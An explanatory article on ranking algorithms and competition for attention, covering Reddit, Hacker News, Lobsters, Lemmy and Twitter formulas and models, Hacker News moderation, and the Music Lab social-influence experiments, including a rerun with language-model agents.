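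This requires two probabilities. The votes give an estimate of the chance that a reader will like the story, (U + 1) / (U + D + 2), where U is the number of upvotes and D the number of downvotes. The chance that a story of age t is new to a random visitor is e^(−t/S), which is the chance that this person hasn't loaded the page since the story appeared. Together they give

expected gain = (U − D) / (U + D + 2) × e^(−t/S)

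Taking natural logarithms turns this into

ln(U − D) − ln(U + D + 2) − t/S

Reddit's score, converted to natural logarithms, is ln(U − D) − t/5.43, where t is the post's age in hours. If S is 5.43 hours, the two expressions differ only in that Reddit's has no middle term. Miller concludes that the hot formula suits people who visit about every five and a half hours.

The missing term makes a large difference. Reddit puts a post with 1,000 upvotes and 800 downvotes above an equally old post with 100 upvotes and no downvotes, because its net score is 200 rather than 100. Miller's formula gives the first post 0.11 and the second 0.98. If twice as many people see a post and vote in the same proportions, both its upvotes and its downvotes double. On Reddit, this raises the post as much as being submitted 3 hours and 46 minutes later would, while its score in Miller's formula hardly changes. Dividing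 by the total number of votes would therefore weaken the reinforcing loop by removing most of the advantage a post gets from being seen by more people.

But it would also make small numbers of votes very powerful. A post with three upvotes and no downvotes would score 0.60, while one with 700 upvotes and 300 downvotes would score 0.40. Miller suggests replacing the 1 and 2 in the estimate with larger numbers, so that a post needs more votes to move far from an even split. Miller concedes that the model treats every liked story as equally valuable, and so moves exceptional ones down too quickly. The model also ignores position bias, since it assumes that everyone who loads the page sees every story.

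Hacker News has no downvotes on stories, so the votes don't show how many people saw a story and passed it over. In a second derivation, Miller (2015), in *Ranking News Items With Upvotes*, estimates this number from the story's age. After time t, a share 1 − e^(−t/S) of all users has visited the site. Dividing the upvotes by that share, and multiplying by the chance that the next visitor hasn't seen the story, gives

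score = U / (e^(t/S) − 1)

For a very young story this is close to a ranking by votes per hour. For an old one it falls exponentially, like Reddit's.

With S set to four hours, a two-hour-old story needs 72 percent more votes in the next hour to keep its score. The Hacker News formula requires 65 percent more and Reddit's requires 20 percent more, so Hacker News comes quite close to the model for frequent visitors. Miller mistakenly gives 38.5 percent for this example. Growth at that rate keeps the estimated share of readers who like the story constant, but does not offset the falling chance that the next visitor has not seen it yet.

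### Penalties, flags and moderators

Penalties, as well as votes and age, affected how stories ranked on the Hacker News front page that Shirriff recorded. Shirriff calculated each story's score from the formula and looked for stories that ranked lower than their scores predicted. One story had a score of 1.65 but ranked between stories with 1.41 and 0.79, so its penalty factor had to be between about 0.5 and 0.85. Using this method, Shirriff found that the site had penalized about 20 percent of front-page stories and 38 percent of second-page stories. The method can't show who or what caused a penalty, and the data cover only a few days in 2013.

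A factor of 0.4 has the same effect as counting each vote as about a third of a vote. It would rank a four-hour-old story where it would otherwise rank at eight hours. Shirriff found a factor of this size on stories with "NSA" in the title, and factors from 0.25 to 0.8 on stories from many popular websites, including YouTube, GitHub and *The Guardian*.

The most sudden drops happened when a story had more comments than upvotes and reached 40 comments. One story then fell from 5th to 22nd place, and another from 17th to below the top 60. The published code multiplies the score of such a story by (votes / comments)^2, starting at about 20 comments. Shirriff suspected that the live site used a cube. With 30 votes and 40 comments, the square multiplies the score by 0.56 and the cube by 0.42. The penalty was meant to stop angry arguments, but a story on the front page also gets more comments because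 more people see it.

Some of these details are out of date. In a discussion that edwintorok (2014) opened with *Hacker News metrics (first rough approach)*, a moderator wrote that the site no longer penalized NSA stories, and that most of the drops people noticed came from user flags and the "voting ring detector", which looks for groups of people who vote together to promote a story. The detector had also penalized Shirriff's own article minutes after it reached the front page, where it would otherwise have been in fifth place. Shirriff later learned that this was a false alarm.

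The current Hacker News FAQ lists five influences on a story's rank besides votes and time: user flags, anti-abuse software, software that demotes overheated discussions, weights for particular accounts or websites, and moderator action. It gives no numbers for them and states that readers can't work out the rank from votes and time alone. Shirriff's 20 percent may therefore be too high or too low for today's site.

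The moderator Dan Gackle, who posts as "dang", has explained parts of this system in comments. Users with at least 31 points of "karma", which they earn mainly through upvotes on their posts, can flag a story they think doesn't belong on the site. Gackle wrote in 2016 that flags make a story more likely to fall, and that enough of them remove it from ordinary view. He wrote in 2020 that the software for overheated discussions sometimes catches a harmless thread, and that moderators then switch it off for that thread. In March 2026, the voting ring detector kept a story involving Y Combinator off the front page until the moderators found out and reversed the penalty, according to Gackle.

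Moderators also lower stories directly. *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship* (DeVault, 2017) compared stories' actual ranks with ranks calculated from the formula, and showed a case where a moderator had changed a story's title and pushed it down the page.

These forms of damping, unlike age, affect some stories much more than others. Political stories are the clearest case. Most either never reach the front page or lose their place there through flags. In December 2025, dang defended this result, arguing that if upvotes alone decided, the most sensational and infuriating topics would fill the page and Hacker News would become a different site. The moderator in the 2014 discussion also described a slower loop among users, in which angry threads drive away thoughtful people and attract those who enjoy the anger.

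Critics in that discussion answered that the system was biased against stories about social issues, even if no line of code mentioned them. The moderator replied that the software detects only flags, not topics. Both statements can be true, since users can flag some topics more than others. One critic proposed closing the comments on sensitive stories instead of demoting the stories. Another user objected that readers would then have no way to rebut a bad article that had received more votes than others.

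Some people also flag stories for political reasons. In January 2026, dang checked every account that had flagged one disputed thread and found about half a dozen, a small fraction of the total, that seemed to flag for no other reason. Moderators usually take flagging rights away from such accounts. They also turn flags off for a political story if it contains important new information and could lead to a good discussion. This information comes from the moderators themselves, and outsiders can't verify it because flags are not public.

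Hacker News also raises the rank of good stories that nobody noticed. Moderators and a few reviewers look for them among old submissions and put them into a "second-chance pool". Software occasionally places a story from the pool near the bottom of the front page by reducing its time decay or adding a few points, dang wrote in 2015. Ordinary votes determine its rank from there. According to an update to the blog post *Randomize HN*, the site had also tried placing new stories at random, but this mostly brought weak stories to the front page for a short time, and human selection worked better.

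### Lobsters: credit for discussion

Lobsters, a smaller site about computing, uses a formula much like Reddit's. It adds the logarithm of a story's votes to its submission time, but a story gains one point for every 22 hours later it is submitted, instead of every 12.5. *How the Lobsters front page works*, Raykar's analysis of the site's public code from January 2026, also describes several adjustments. A story gets 0.25 points if the submitter wrote it, the same as if it had been submitted five and a half hours later. Subject tags can also raise or lower the score, and tags such as "rant" lower it.

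On Lobsters, an upvote on a comment counts half as much toward a story's rank as an upvote on the story itself, unless the comment comes from the story's submitter. The total from comments can't exceed the story's own score, so discussion can at most roughly double the number inside the logarithm, which helps the story as much as being 6.6 hours newer. A story with few votes and a long argument under it gains little, though it doesn't suffer the sudden drop that Shirriff saw on Hacker News. Stories with a negative starting adjustment, such as a new rant, get no credit for comments.

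Raykar considers the formula sound but thinks that moderation, the narrow subject and the invitation system for new members do more to shape the site. Raykar also concludes from the formula that early upvotes count for a lot and can easily lift a story to the front page. This is a general drawback of logarithmic scoring, which limits how far a large lead in votes can carry a post but increases the influence of the first few voters.

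### Comments without a time term

Comments under a post also compete for readers, and a ranking that ignores age gives the early ones an advantage. Reddit's "Best" order for comments is such a ranking. *Sorting*, mitodl's guide to the ranking methods in Reddit's code, calls it a "confidence" sort. The method estimates the share of voters who like a comment and uses the low end of the plausible range, so a comment with few votes gets a cautious score.

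With an 80 percent confidence interval, a comment with one upvote and no downvotes scores 0.38. One with 10 upvotes and no downvotes scores 0.86, about the same as one with 90 upvotes and 10 downvotes. A late comment can therefore catch up after relatively few votes, but it starts near the bottom of a long thread, where few people will see it and vote.

Lemmy, free software for running Reddit-like sites, has a formula meant to prevent this. Lemmy's *Trending / Hot / Best Sorting algorithm* argues that Reddit gives early comments an "overwhelming advantage" and turns each thread into a race to comment first. It ranks both posts and comments by

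rank = 10,000 × log(3 + upvotes − downvotes) / (age in hours + 2)^1.8

Lemmy's formula replaces the logarithm with zero for anything with a net score of −2 or less. A new comment with a net score of 1 starts above an hour-old comment with a score of 10. Differences in age matter less as comments get older. After two days, an hour's difference changes the rank by only about 4 percent, so votes almost entirely determine the order of an old thread. Hacker News also ranks comments with a time term, but Lemmy's developers criticize it for not putting votes on a logarithmic scale, which they chose because "votes tend to snowball".

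Lemmy's formula for posts penalizes age far more than Reddit's, although both contain a logarithm. Reddit adds the time term to the logarithm, whereas Lemmy divides the logarithm by a power of the age. In the earlier example, the newer post scores five times as high as the older one on Lemmy, and the eight-hour-old post would need about ten billion votes to match it. A Lemmy post with a moderate number of votes can outrank any older post, however popular, if the difference in age is large enough.

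### Reddit's For You feed

Reddit's home feed, which shows each user a personal selection of posts, moved away from a simple formula years ago. Its older "Best" order for posts, separate from the one for comments, used upvotes, downvotes, age and the time a user had spent in a community. Social Media Today reported that Reddit then replaced it on mobile devices with a personalized order that machine learning keeps adjusting. Later, Reddit removed the other sorting options from the home feed and made "Best" the default. Reddit said that over 99 percent of users sorted their home feed only by "Best" or "New", according to Adweek's *reddit adds latest feed tweaks home feed sort controls*.

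On October 28, 2026, Reddit announced that it would split the home feed in two. The For You feed mixes posts from communities a user has joined with recommendations from others, while Following leaves out the recommendations. For example, someone who reads about Google's phones might see posts about Samsung's in For You (Oberoi, 2026, *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's book*). For You comes first on the screen, but the app opens with whichever feed the user last viewed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit introduces For You feed*). Reddit planned to roll out the change worldwide over the following weeks.

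Earlier in 2026, Reddit had announced the end of r/all, a feed of popular posts from the whole site. Slashdot's *Reddit Is Getting a 'For You' Feed* (2026) quotes a report that the company wanted to simplify the site and improve personalization. In a feed like r/all, a vote could raise a post for everyone who viewed the feed. In a personalized feed, a post's position is different for each user, and a vote may raise it for only some of them.

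Votes still matter on Reddit, which writes in its App Store description that voting "raises or lowers a post's visibility". The company's changelogs, reproduced in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), describe For You as "an adaptation of your existing home feed", so it probably kept much of the earlier personalized ranking. According to the changelogs, Reddit leaves an account's posts out of recommendations if it has asked the account to prove that it is human or to register as automated, and the account has done neither.

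But Reddit has not disclosed how much weight For You gives to votes, age, comments or its predictions of what a user will like. It also hasn't explained how it orders posts within Following, although it was testing sorting options in October. We can't infer these details from the old hot formula, which doesn't explain some of the patterns Chan and colleagues found even on r/popular in 2022 and 2023. With the other factors they measured held equal, posts with twice as many comments had 92 percent higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later, although the hot formula doesn't use comments. Posts with twice the net votes had 48 percent lower odds, which the researchers suspect reflects something they didn't measure, such as the strength of the competing posts.

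Auditing For You in the same way would be much harder. All users saw the same r/popular, so Chan and colleagues needed only one list, which they collected through Reddit's public data interface. A study of For You would need many accounts with different habits, or volunteers willing to share their feeds. Reddit stopped taking new requests for access to the interface on October 31, 2026, and plans to close it completely in March 2027.

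## Twitter topics: many items competing for the same attention

A story on Digg or Hacker News drops in the ranking partly because it ages. A Twitter topic can also fade because other topics displace it, even while it is still fresh. If a reader's feed shows ten posts and ten new ones arrive every hour, each post stays visible for an hour. If twenty arrive every hour, each stays visible for half an hour.

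Most research on this kind of damping uses Twitter, now called X. Its users see posts ("tweets") from the accounts they follow and can repost ("retweet") them to their own followers. Researchers can use hashtags, labels such as #Egypt, to count the posts on a topic. Topics on Twitter spread by reposting, so these studies show competition for attention, not vote ranking.

### A model in which no topic is better

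*Whether tweets live or die depends more on network, competition for attention*, a 2012 release from Indiana University, describes a model of this competition that Weng, Flammini, Vespignani and Menczer built that year. Each simulated user has a chronological list of recent posts, each about one topic, or "meme". Users post about something new or pass on what they have seen, and their posts appear on their neighbors' lists. Posts stay on a list for a limited time, which represents limited attention. A memory mechanism also lets users develop lasting interests.

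The researchers compared the simulations with 120 million retweets by 12.5 million users, covering 1.3 million hashtags. They ran the model on a scaled-down network and made attention scarcer or more plentiful by changing how long posts stayed on the lists. The model produced the same kind of extreme differences in popularity and lifespan as the real hashtags. When the researchers removed either the network structure or the limit on attention, its results no longer fitted the data.

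*Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (Gleeson, Ward and colleagues, 2013) uses a simpler model to show why a few topics win. Each user's screen holds only one topic. At each step, the program picks a random user, who starts a new topic with a small probability and otherwise tweets the topic already on the screen. Either way, the tweet replaces whatever was on the followers' screens.

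Suppose everyone has ten followers and follows ten others, and one tweet in 100 starts a new topic. A new topic begins on 11 screens, its author's and the ten followers'. Other people overwrite each user's screen about ten times for every tweet the user sends, so a given screen has about a 91 percent chance of losing the topic before its owner tweets it. The chance that this happens on all 11 screens, so that the topic never gets a second tweet, is 0.91^11, or about 35 percent.

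Each tweet about a surviving topic puts it on about ten more screens, but other topics overwrite each screen showing it ten times as often as the screen's owner tweets. These gains and losses almost balance, so the number of screens showing the topic drifts at random. Most topics soon drift to zero, but a few happen to drift very high first.

Gleeson and colleagues derived a formula for this process in which the share of topics with at least n tweets falls roughly as 1/√n, up to a cutoff, so quadrupling n roughly halves that share. In the example, the average topic gets 100 tweets, but only about 7 percent of topics get more than that. About 1.7 percent get more than 1,000 tweets, and these topics account for roughly three quarters of all tweets. Every topic has the same appeal, so this inequality comes entirely from chance.

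Unlike the Pólya urn, this model doesn't make an early lead permanent. A topic on many screens gets more tweets, but it can also lose more screens. Kim, Park and Yook (2016), in *The origin of the criticality in meme popularity distribution on complex networks*, found that the pattern depends on a balance between new topics appearing and existing topics dying out, which holds as long as new topics are fairly rare.

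The model with one-topic screens is too simple to reproduce how hashtags grow over time. *Effects of Network Structure, Competition and Memory Time on Social Spreading Phenomena* extends the model and reports that fitting such data requires users who can remember more than one topic, with memories of varying length.

Menczer concluded that "at a statistical level" the model can explain the overall pattern without differences in appeal, influential users or outside events. Those things may still have an effect on Twitter. As with the Digg models, a distribution that luck can produce may also arise from real differences between items, and according to the Indiana release, the researchers did not find that the message is irrelevant.

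### How trending topics grew

Twitter also displayed a list of "trending topics" chosen by a secret algorithm. For *Trends in Social Media* (2011), Asur, Huberman and colleagues checked this list every 20 minutes for 40 days in September and October 2010. Each time, they collected the previous 20 minutes of tweets on every listed topic, for a total of 16.3 million tweets on 3,361 topics.

Asur and colleagues applied Wu and Huberman's model of growth on Digg to Twitter topics. The model's decay factor, γ(t), is the average growth of a topic's total in the t-th 20-minute interval. To measure it, they divided each topic's total by its total one interval earlier, averaged these ratios over all topics and subtracted 1. The result was close to proportional to 1/t, a simpler curve than the stretched exponential that Wu and Huberman had fitted to Digg.

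As with votes on Digg, relative growth can fall while the flow stays steady. A topic that gets exactly 1,000 tweets in every interval shows nearly the same 1/t pattern:

| Interval | Total tweets | Growth over the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | – |
| 2 | 2,000 | 100% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 50% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 33% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 25% |
| 11 | 11,000 | 10% |

If a topic's total grows linearly, its growth rate in interval t is 1/(t − 1). Asur and colleagues worked in the other direction and showed that if γ(t) is 1/t, the logarithm of the total grows like the logarithm of t, so the total grows linearly. They then checked the totals directly and found mostly linear growth, especially for topics that trended for more than four hours.

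The data omit much of the decline because they cover a topic only while it is on the list. Twitter's limit of 1,500 tweets per search could also have made the growth of very busy topics look linear, but Asur and colleagues report that searching every 20 minutes let them collect all the tweets.

They attribute the steady flow to new visitors who keep seeing the list, a constant fraction of whom tweet about what they see. Visibility would then drive a loop, as it does on a site ranked by votes. But *Attentional DoS* (2026), a study of repeated reposting on X, cites a 2023 causal estimate that the extra exposure from trending produced only a modest number of additional posts. Competition could also produce linear growth. In the Gleeson model, two topics spread exponentially while most screens are empty. Once every screen shows one or the other, each topic gains screens as fast as it loses them,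 and its total number of tweets grows at a steady rate.

Most topics stayed on the list for only 20 to 40 minutes at a time, though about a third of them left and came back. Among those that lasted more than ten intervals, the durations fitted a constant 12 percent chance of dropping off in each interval. At that rate, half of the remaining topics disappear every 1 hour and 48 minutes. A constant chance would make sense if competing topics, rather than age, pushed them off. However, Asur and colleagues' mathematical argument for it assumes that γ has stopped falling, which doesn't fit well with their own 1/t curve.

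Large followings didn't explain which topics trended. Among users who had tweeted early about at least five trending topics, the number of such topics had a correlation of only 0.01 with follower count and 0.22 with how often they tweeted. Asur and colleagues concluded that content mattered more, and noted that news organizations were among the most retweeted accounts. But luck could also explain which topics trended, and the model by Weng and colleagues shows how large an effect luck alone could have.

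### Faster turnover from 2013 to 2016

In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019), Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues used about 43 billion tweets to find the world's 50 most used hashtags for every hour from 2013 to 2016. The hourly lists for one year have 438,000 places (8,760 hours times 50). Dividing that by the number of different hashtags on the lists that year, which is in the paper's supplement, gives the average number of hours a hashtag spent in the top 50.

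| Year | Different hashtags in the top 50 | Average hours per hashtag |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 25,031 | 17.5 |
| 2014 | 31,012 | 14.1 |
| 2015 | 32,945 | 13.3 |
| 2016 | 36,703 | 11.9 |

These figures add up all the hours a hashtag spent in the top 50 over a year, even if they weren't consecutive. A hashtag that spent six hours there on each of two days has a total of 12 hours.

Hashtags also rose and fell more steeply, while their peaks stayed about the same height on average. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues fitted curves to the relative day-to-day changes, and the median of those curves rose from about 15 percent in 2013 to 38 percent in 2016. Films, popular Google search terms and Reddit discussions showed a similar acceleration, but Wikipedia articles and scientific papers showed hardly any.

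To explain this, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues adapted a standard model of species competing for food. In simplified form, the rate at which posting on a topic grows is

production rate × current posts × (1 − consumption rate × recent posts on this topic − c × current posts on all other topics)

The first part is growth by imitation, in which posts on a topic lead to more posts on it. The second is saturation, in which people get bored with a topic they have seen a lot of. They gradually forget older posts, so a topic can return. The third is competition between topics, with strength c. A new topic grows quickly at first, then saturation slows it down, and as it shrinks, other topics have room to grow.

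In a simplified model with a single topic and a public that never forgets, the topic's peak depends only on the ratio of the production rate to the consumption rate. If faster communication doubles both rates, the topic reaches the same peak but rises and falls in half the time and gets half as many posts in total. In the full model with 300 topics, raising both rates together also made the slopes steeper without changing the peaks much. Shorter memory, stronger competition or more topics did not have this effect.

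In this model, saturation rather than competition therefore speeds up turnover. A topic's own saturation makes it decline faster even when it has no competitors. Competition lowers every topic's activity and determines how quickly others can grow when one declines.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues fitted the model to the daily gains of 2016. To represent 2013, they lowered only the shared production and consumption rate, from 12 to 9. The simulated and real distributions of gains differed by at most 1 percentage point for 2016 and 11 points for 2013, so changing this rate alone captures the direction of the trend better than its size.

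### Changes in Twitter and its users

The hashtag data can't show whether the same people were moving on faster. The number of tweets per week with a top-50 hashtag doubled from two to four million between late 2013 and the end of 2016. Existing users may have been posting more, as the model assumes, or Twitter may have had different users. If more hashtags came from countries in different time zones, for example, each might lead for only a few hours while its users were awake. A release on the Bernstein Network website also says that the data support a claim only about collective attention, not about individuals.

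Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found the same increase in turnover when they used the top 0.1 or 0.5 percent of hashtags instead of a fixed number, so it is not just a result of more hashtags competing for 50 places. Changes in Twitter's software, or in how people used hashtags, could also have increased turnover, and this check doesn't rule them out. Manipulation is another possible cause. Research cited in *Attentional DoS* describes bots that fake a trend by posting together for a short time and then deleting their posts.

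More elections or disasters in a year would also bring more sudden peaks, but the model doesn't include outside events. According to the supplement, most of these systems do respond to such events, and adding random shocks would make the model more realistic.

### New tests in 2026

Three studies from 2026 are relevant to these models, but none extends the hashtag series beyond 2016. Medo and Rozanova most directly challenge the idea that competition acts as damping. Their Reddit study found that a hit took comments from other posts only briefly. They found even less competition in the comment sections of 3,087 BBC sports articles. Commenting on existing articles normally fell by about 5 percent from one ten-minute period to the next, and the arrival of a hit changed that rate by only about 2 percent, well within what chance could produce.

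Medo and Rozanova checked that their method could detect competition by applying it to simulated articles, with total attention ranging from fixed to fully flexible. It detected an effect unless attention was at least 96 percent flexible. In US cinemas, they found weak competition, as a major new film cost others about 5 percent of their revenue over five weeks. The method works best when hits take off at once, so it is less informative about topics that build up slowly through reposting.

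Reposts on Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter, show that a new topic can both expand total attention and displace other topics. Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026), in *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?*, studied 645.5 million reposts from before and after the war between Iran, the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026. Users who reposted more about the war generally also reposted more about other topics, so the war did not simply replace those topics.

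However, among 849,032 users active throughout the study, the new war's average share of reposts rose by 2.2 percentage points in the first three months, while the share of other political topics, excluding the conflicts in Ukraine and Palestine, fell by 3.9 points. The war can't account for all of that fall, because non-political posts also gained 1.5 points. The Israel–Palestine conflict gained 0.3 points, which suggests that a new topic can benefit a closely related one. Many users who had focused on the war in Ukraine switched to the new war, but some later switched back.

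Rusu, Gros and Sándor (2026), in *Maximally chaotic competition for attention in the cultural domain*, examined how predictable Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues' model is. The model has no random events once a simulation starts, and all its topics follow the same rule. Yet it is chaotic over a wide range of settings, so a tiny difference at the start can change which topics lead later. The settings fitted to Twitter lie close to the point where such differences grow fastest. Rusu and colleagues suspect the same for Reddit, but did not calculate how fast differences grow for settings in Reddit's range.

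They also simulated charts of the most popular items. As items rose and fell faster relative to the charting period, the distribution of chart lifetimes developed a longer tail, with some items lasting much longer than others. An average like the 11.9 hours for 2016 can therefore hide large differences between hashtags.

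## Music Lab: the same songs in separate worlds

The Twitter models show that luck alone can make one topic far more popular than another, but nobody can rerun Twitter to measure luck's role. In 2004, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, then at Columbia University, built a small market that they could run several times at once. Their website, Music Lab, offered free songs by unknown bands and secretly assigned each visitor to one of several parallel worlds.

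### How Music Lab worked

The songs came from PureVolume, a site where bands posted their music. Salganik and colleagues took a random sample of its paying members and left out bands that people might know, such as any that had played in more than ten US states. Of the 51 bands that agreed to take part, they used the 48 that fit on the screen. A radio DJ and a music editor recognized none of them. The researchers also asked visitors about three bands they had left out and one that didn't exist. About 15 percent claimed to have at least heard of the fake band, compared with 12 to 23 percent for the real ones, so the songs were probably new to nearly everyone.

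Most of the 14,341 participants came from Bolt, a website for teenagers and young adults. Participants saw a menu of band names and song titles. Clicking on a title played the song, and they rated it from one to five stars before deciding whether to download it. They could then go back and try others. On average they listened to nearly four songs and downloaded just over one, but the median participant listened to one song and downloaded none.

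The software sent 20 percent of visitors to an independent world, where they saw no download counts. It sent 10 percent to each of eight influence worlds, where a number beside each song showed how many people in that world had downloaded it. Every count started at zero. The independent world received about 1,400 visitors and each influence world about 700.

Salganik and colleagues ran this design twice. In the grid experiment, from October to December 2004, 7,149 people saw the songs in 16 rows and three columns. The site shuffled the order for each person, so a song's popularity had no effect on its position. In the list experiment, from December 2004 to March 2005, another 7,192 people saw the songs in a single column. The site sorted the songs from most to least downloaded in the influence worlds and shuffled them in the independent world.

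### The three measures

A song's success was its market share, meaning its downloads divided by all downloads in its world. Its appeal was its market share in the independent world. Appeal reflects the title as well as the music, because visitors had to pick a song before they could hear it.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares. The independent world had twice as many visitors as each of the others, so they randomly split its visitors in half 1,000 times and averaged the results.

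The researchers measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its market share between every pair of worlds. If a song had 6, 3 and 1 percent of the downloads in three worlds, the pairs would differ by 3, 5 and 2 percentage points, for an average of 3.3. With eight worlds, they averaged 28 pairs for each song and then took the mean over all 48 songs.

For comparison, they used the differences between random halves of the independent world, which differ only by chance. In the grid experiment each half had about 790 downloads, or 16 per song, so chance alone would make two halves differ by four or five downloads for a typical song. That is about 0.6 percentage points, close to the 0.5 in the data. The influence worlds have a similar amount of noise, so only the excess over the independent world is evidence of social influence.

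### Inequality and unpredictability both rose

The Gini values below come from Salganik and Watts (2009), *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, and the unpredictability values come from Krumme and colleagues.

| | Gini coefficient | Unpredictability (percentage points) | Visitors who tried the most popular song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, independent world | 0.24 | 0.5 | about 8% |
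| Grid, influence worlds | 0.28–0.42 | 0.8 | about 20% |
| List, independent world | 0.19 | 0.4 | about 8% |
| List, influence worlds | 0.45–0.56 | 1.3 | almost 50% |

In both experiments, all eight influence worlds were more unequal than the independent world. Every influence world in the list experiment was also more unequal than any in the grid experiment. Salganik and Watts compare this gap to the difference in income inequality between countries such as France and countries such as Nigeria.

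The average song had a market share of 2.1 percent, so an unpredictability of 1.3 percentage points is large. Unpredictability was about 50 percent higher in the list experiment than in the grid experiment, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). The differences between influence and independent worlds were clearly significant in both experiments.

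### Why the best songs rarely failed

Salganik and colleagues found that the most appealing songs never did very badly and the least appealing never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. This is probably because a song needed people both to try it and to want it afterwards. An unlucky start mostly affected how many people tried it. In the list experiment, a given visitor still had about a 5 percent chance of listening to a particular song in the middle of the ranking, which gave that song around 35 listeners per world. If the song was very good, many of those listeners would download it and it would start to climb. A bad song near the top had far more listeners, but few of them downloaded it.

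Songs of middling appeal were too similar to rank reliably. In the grid experiment, the average song got only 17 downloads per world, so a few early downloads could move it many places. These middling songs had the least predictable ranks, but market share was least predictable for the best songs, because a song that sometimes becomes a big hit can gain or lose several percentage points.

Averaging over many worlds removes most of the luck. The songs' average ranks in the grid and list experiments had a correlation of 0.93. But a record company, or a person who posts a link, gets only one world. Salganik and Watts found that, in a single influence world of the list experiment, knowing every song's appeal reduced the total error in predicting market shares by only 16 percent, compared with guessing equal shares for all songs.

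In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the human data to test whether the songs' appeal or the choices of the first 30 people better predicted later market shares in each world. The early choices were the better predictor in the list experiment, but not in the grid experiment.

### Counts and positions changed together

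The main weakness of Music Lab is that sorting the songs in the list experiment both made their popularity more obvious and gave the popular ones better positions. The greater inequality could therefore come from social influence, position bias or both.

The share of visitors who were women or girls also differed, at 36 percent in the grid experiment and 74 percent in the list experiment, because the researchers had recruited from different parts of Bolt and a popular blog had mentioned the grid experiment. Changing the grid to a column affected which songs people tried, even without counts, which is probably why the Gini coefficient of the independent world fell from 0.24 to 0.19. Each experiment assigned visitors to worlds at random, so these differences affect only comparisons between the two experiments.

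The grid experiment isolates the effect of the counts, because a song's position there did not depend on its popularity. Counts alone raised the average Gini coefficient from 0.24 to about 0.35. Neither experiment tested a list sorted by downloads with the counts hidden. Lerman and Hogg later tested that arrangement with science stories and found that early leads grew, so position alone could explain some of the extra inequality in the list experiment.

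Krumme and colleagues tried to separate these influences with a model in which a visitor first picks a song to try and then decides whether to download it. The chance of trying a song is proportional to

position factor × (α × title pull + downloads so far)

Title pull is the song's share of all listens in the independent world. The position factor measures how often people there clicked on a given place on the screen, whatever song was in it. After listening, the visitor downloads the song with a fixed probability, regardless of its download count.

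The constant α sets how much titles matter compared with downloads. The best fit was 900 for the grid experiment and 200 for the list experiment. Since the average title pull is 1/48, an average title counted as much as 19 downloads in the grid and 4 in the list. In the list experiment, the first four downloads would therefore have roughly doubled the chance that the next visitor tried an average song, even before it moved up the page.

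Simulations with this model came close to the real results. In the grid, the average Gini coefficient was 0.40 in the simulations and 0.35 in the real data. In the list, it was 0.52 in the simulations and 0.51 in the real data. Simulated unpredictability was within about 10 percent of the measured value in both.

The position factors also help explain why visitors tried the least popular songs in the sorted list slightly more often than those just above them. Salganik and Watts suggested that some people might be deliberately avoiding popular songs, or that the layout might be responsible. The layout explains at least part of it, because visitors also clicked more often on the last song in the column in the independent world, where nobody saw counts.

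Krumme and colleagues have only indirect evidence that the counts had no effect on downloading after a listen. They found that how strongly a song's title attracted listeners was unrelated to how often those listeners downloaded it, but they measured this in the independent world, where listeners saw no counts. The model's good fit shows that an effect on which songs people tried is enough to explain the results, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect on downloading.

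In the list experiment, 40.1 percent of listens led to a download in the influence worlds, compared with 37.7 percent in the independent world. The download counts may have made people like the songs more, or may only have led them to better songs.

If the two-step account is right, visible download counts led people to waste their limited attention more than the counts distorted their taste. A good song that few people tried got few downloads, but those who did try it judged it much as they would have without the counts.

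### A rerun with language models

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design in 2026 with language models in place of people. Each simulated visitor had an invented age, background and taste in music. It chose four of 48 new songs by their titles, read the lyrics and recommended any that it liked. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran one independent world and 16 with visible counts, eight listing the songs in random order and eight in sorted order.

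The same kind of simulated visitor took part in every condition, so this comparison isolates the effect of sorting better than the comparison between the original experiments does. Sorting made success less predictable for 12 of the 13 models. Even when songs appeared in random order with their counts shown, success was less predictable with every model than with the human visitors to the grid experiment. The least capable models generally followed the counts most closely.

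The comparison with people is rough. The programs had no music to listen to and had to try exactly four songs, while a person could stop after one. The sorted worlds also showed the counts, so we can't use them to separate out the effect of position.

### Turning the chart upside down

Luck gave some songs an undeserved lead in the original worlds, but usually a small one. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested what would happen if a false lead were as large as possible. The experiment had 12,207 participants and used the same 48 songs in a list sorted by downloads.

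After a start-up period with true download counts, the researchers reversed the ranking in two worlds. The most popular song swapped places and counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the 47th, and so on through all 24 pairs. Later visitors saw these false counts, and their own downloads added to them. This is a far stronger manipulation than the single early votes that other researchers have added on working sites.

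For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The false counts also led to fewer downloads overall, probably because visitors spent their few listens on the songs at the top, which were now mostly weaker, and liked less of what they heard.

Van de Rijt's later reanalysis, *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), gives a more hopeful picture of the 20 pairs in which the swap had favored the less appealing song. In every pair, in both worlds, later visitors gave the less appealing song a smaller share of the pair's downloads than the false counts had shown. In most pairs, they downloaded the more appealing song more often, even though it was lower on the page.

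These findings are compatible, because a weak song could get many more downloads than it would have with its true count and still lose ground to its partner. Recovery could be slow. In the second half of the period after the swap, the original top song beat the original bottom song by 99 downloads to 58 in one world, but only by 75 to 74 in the other. The experiment ended while the ranking was still changing, so some false leads might have lasted.

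### A different group of visitors

Salganik and Watts also repeated the list experiment with people less like Bolt's users. They emailed participants in an unrelated earlier study, and 2,930 people took part, split among one independent world and two influence worlds. This group seems to overlap with the participants in the inversion experiment, so the two studies are probably not fully independent.

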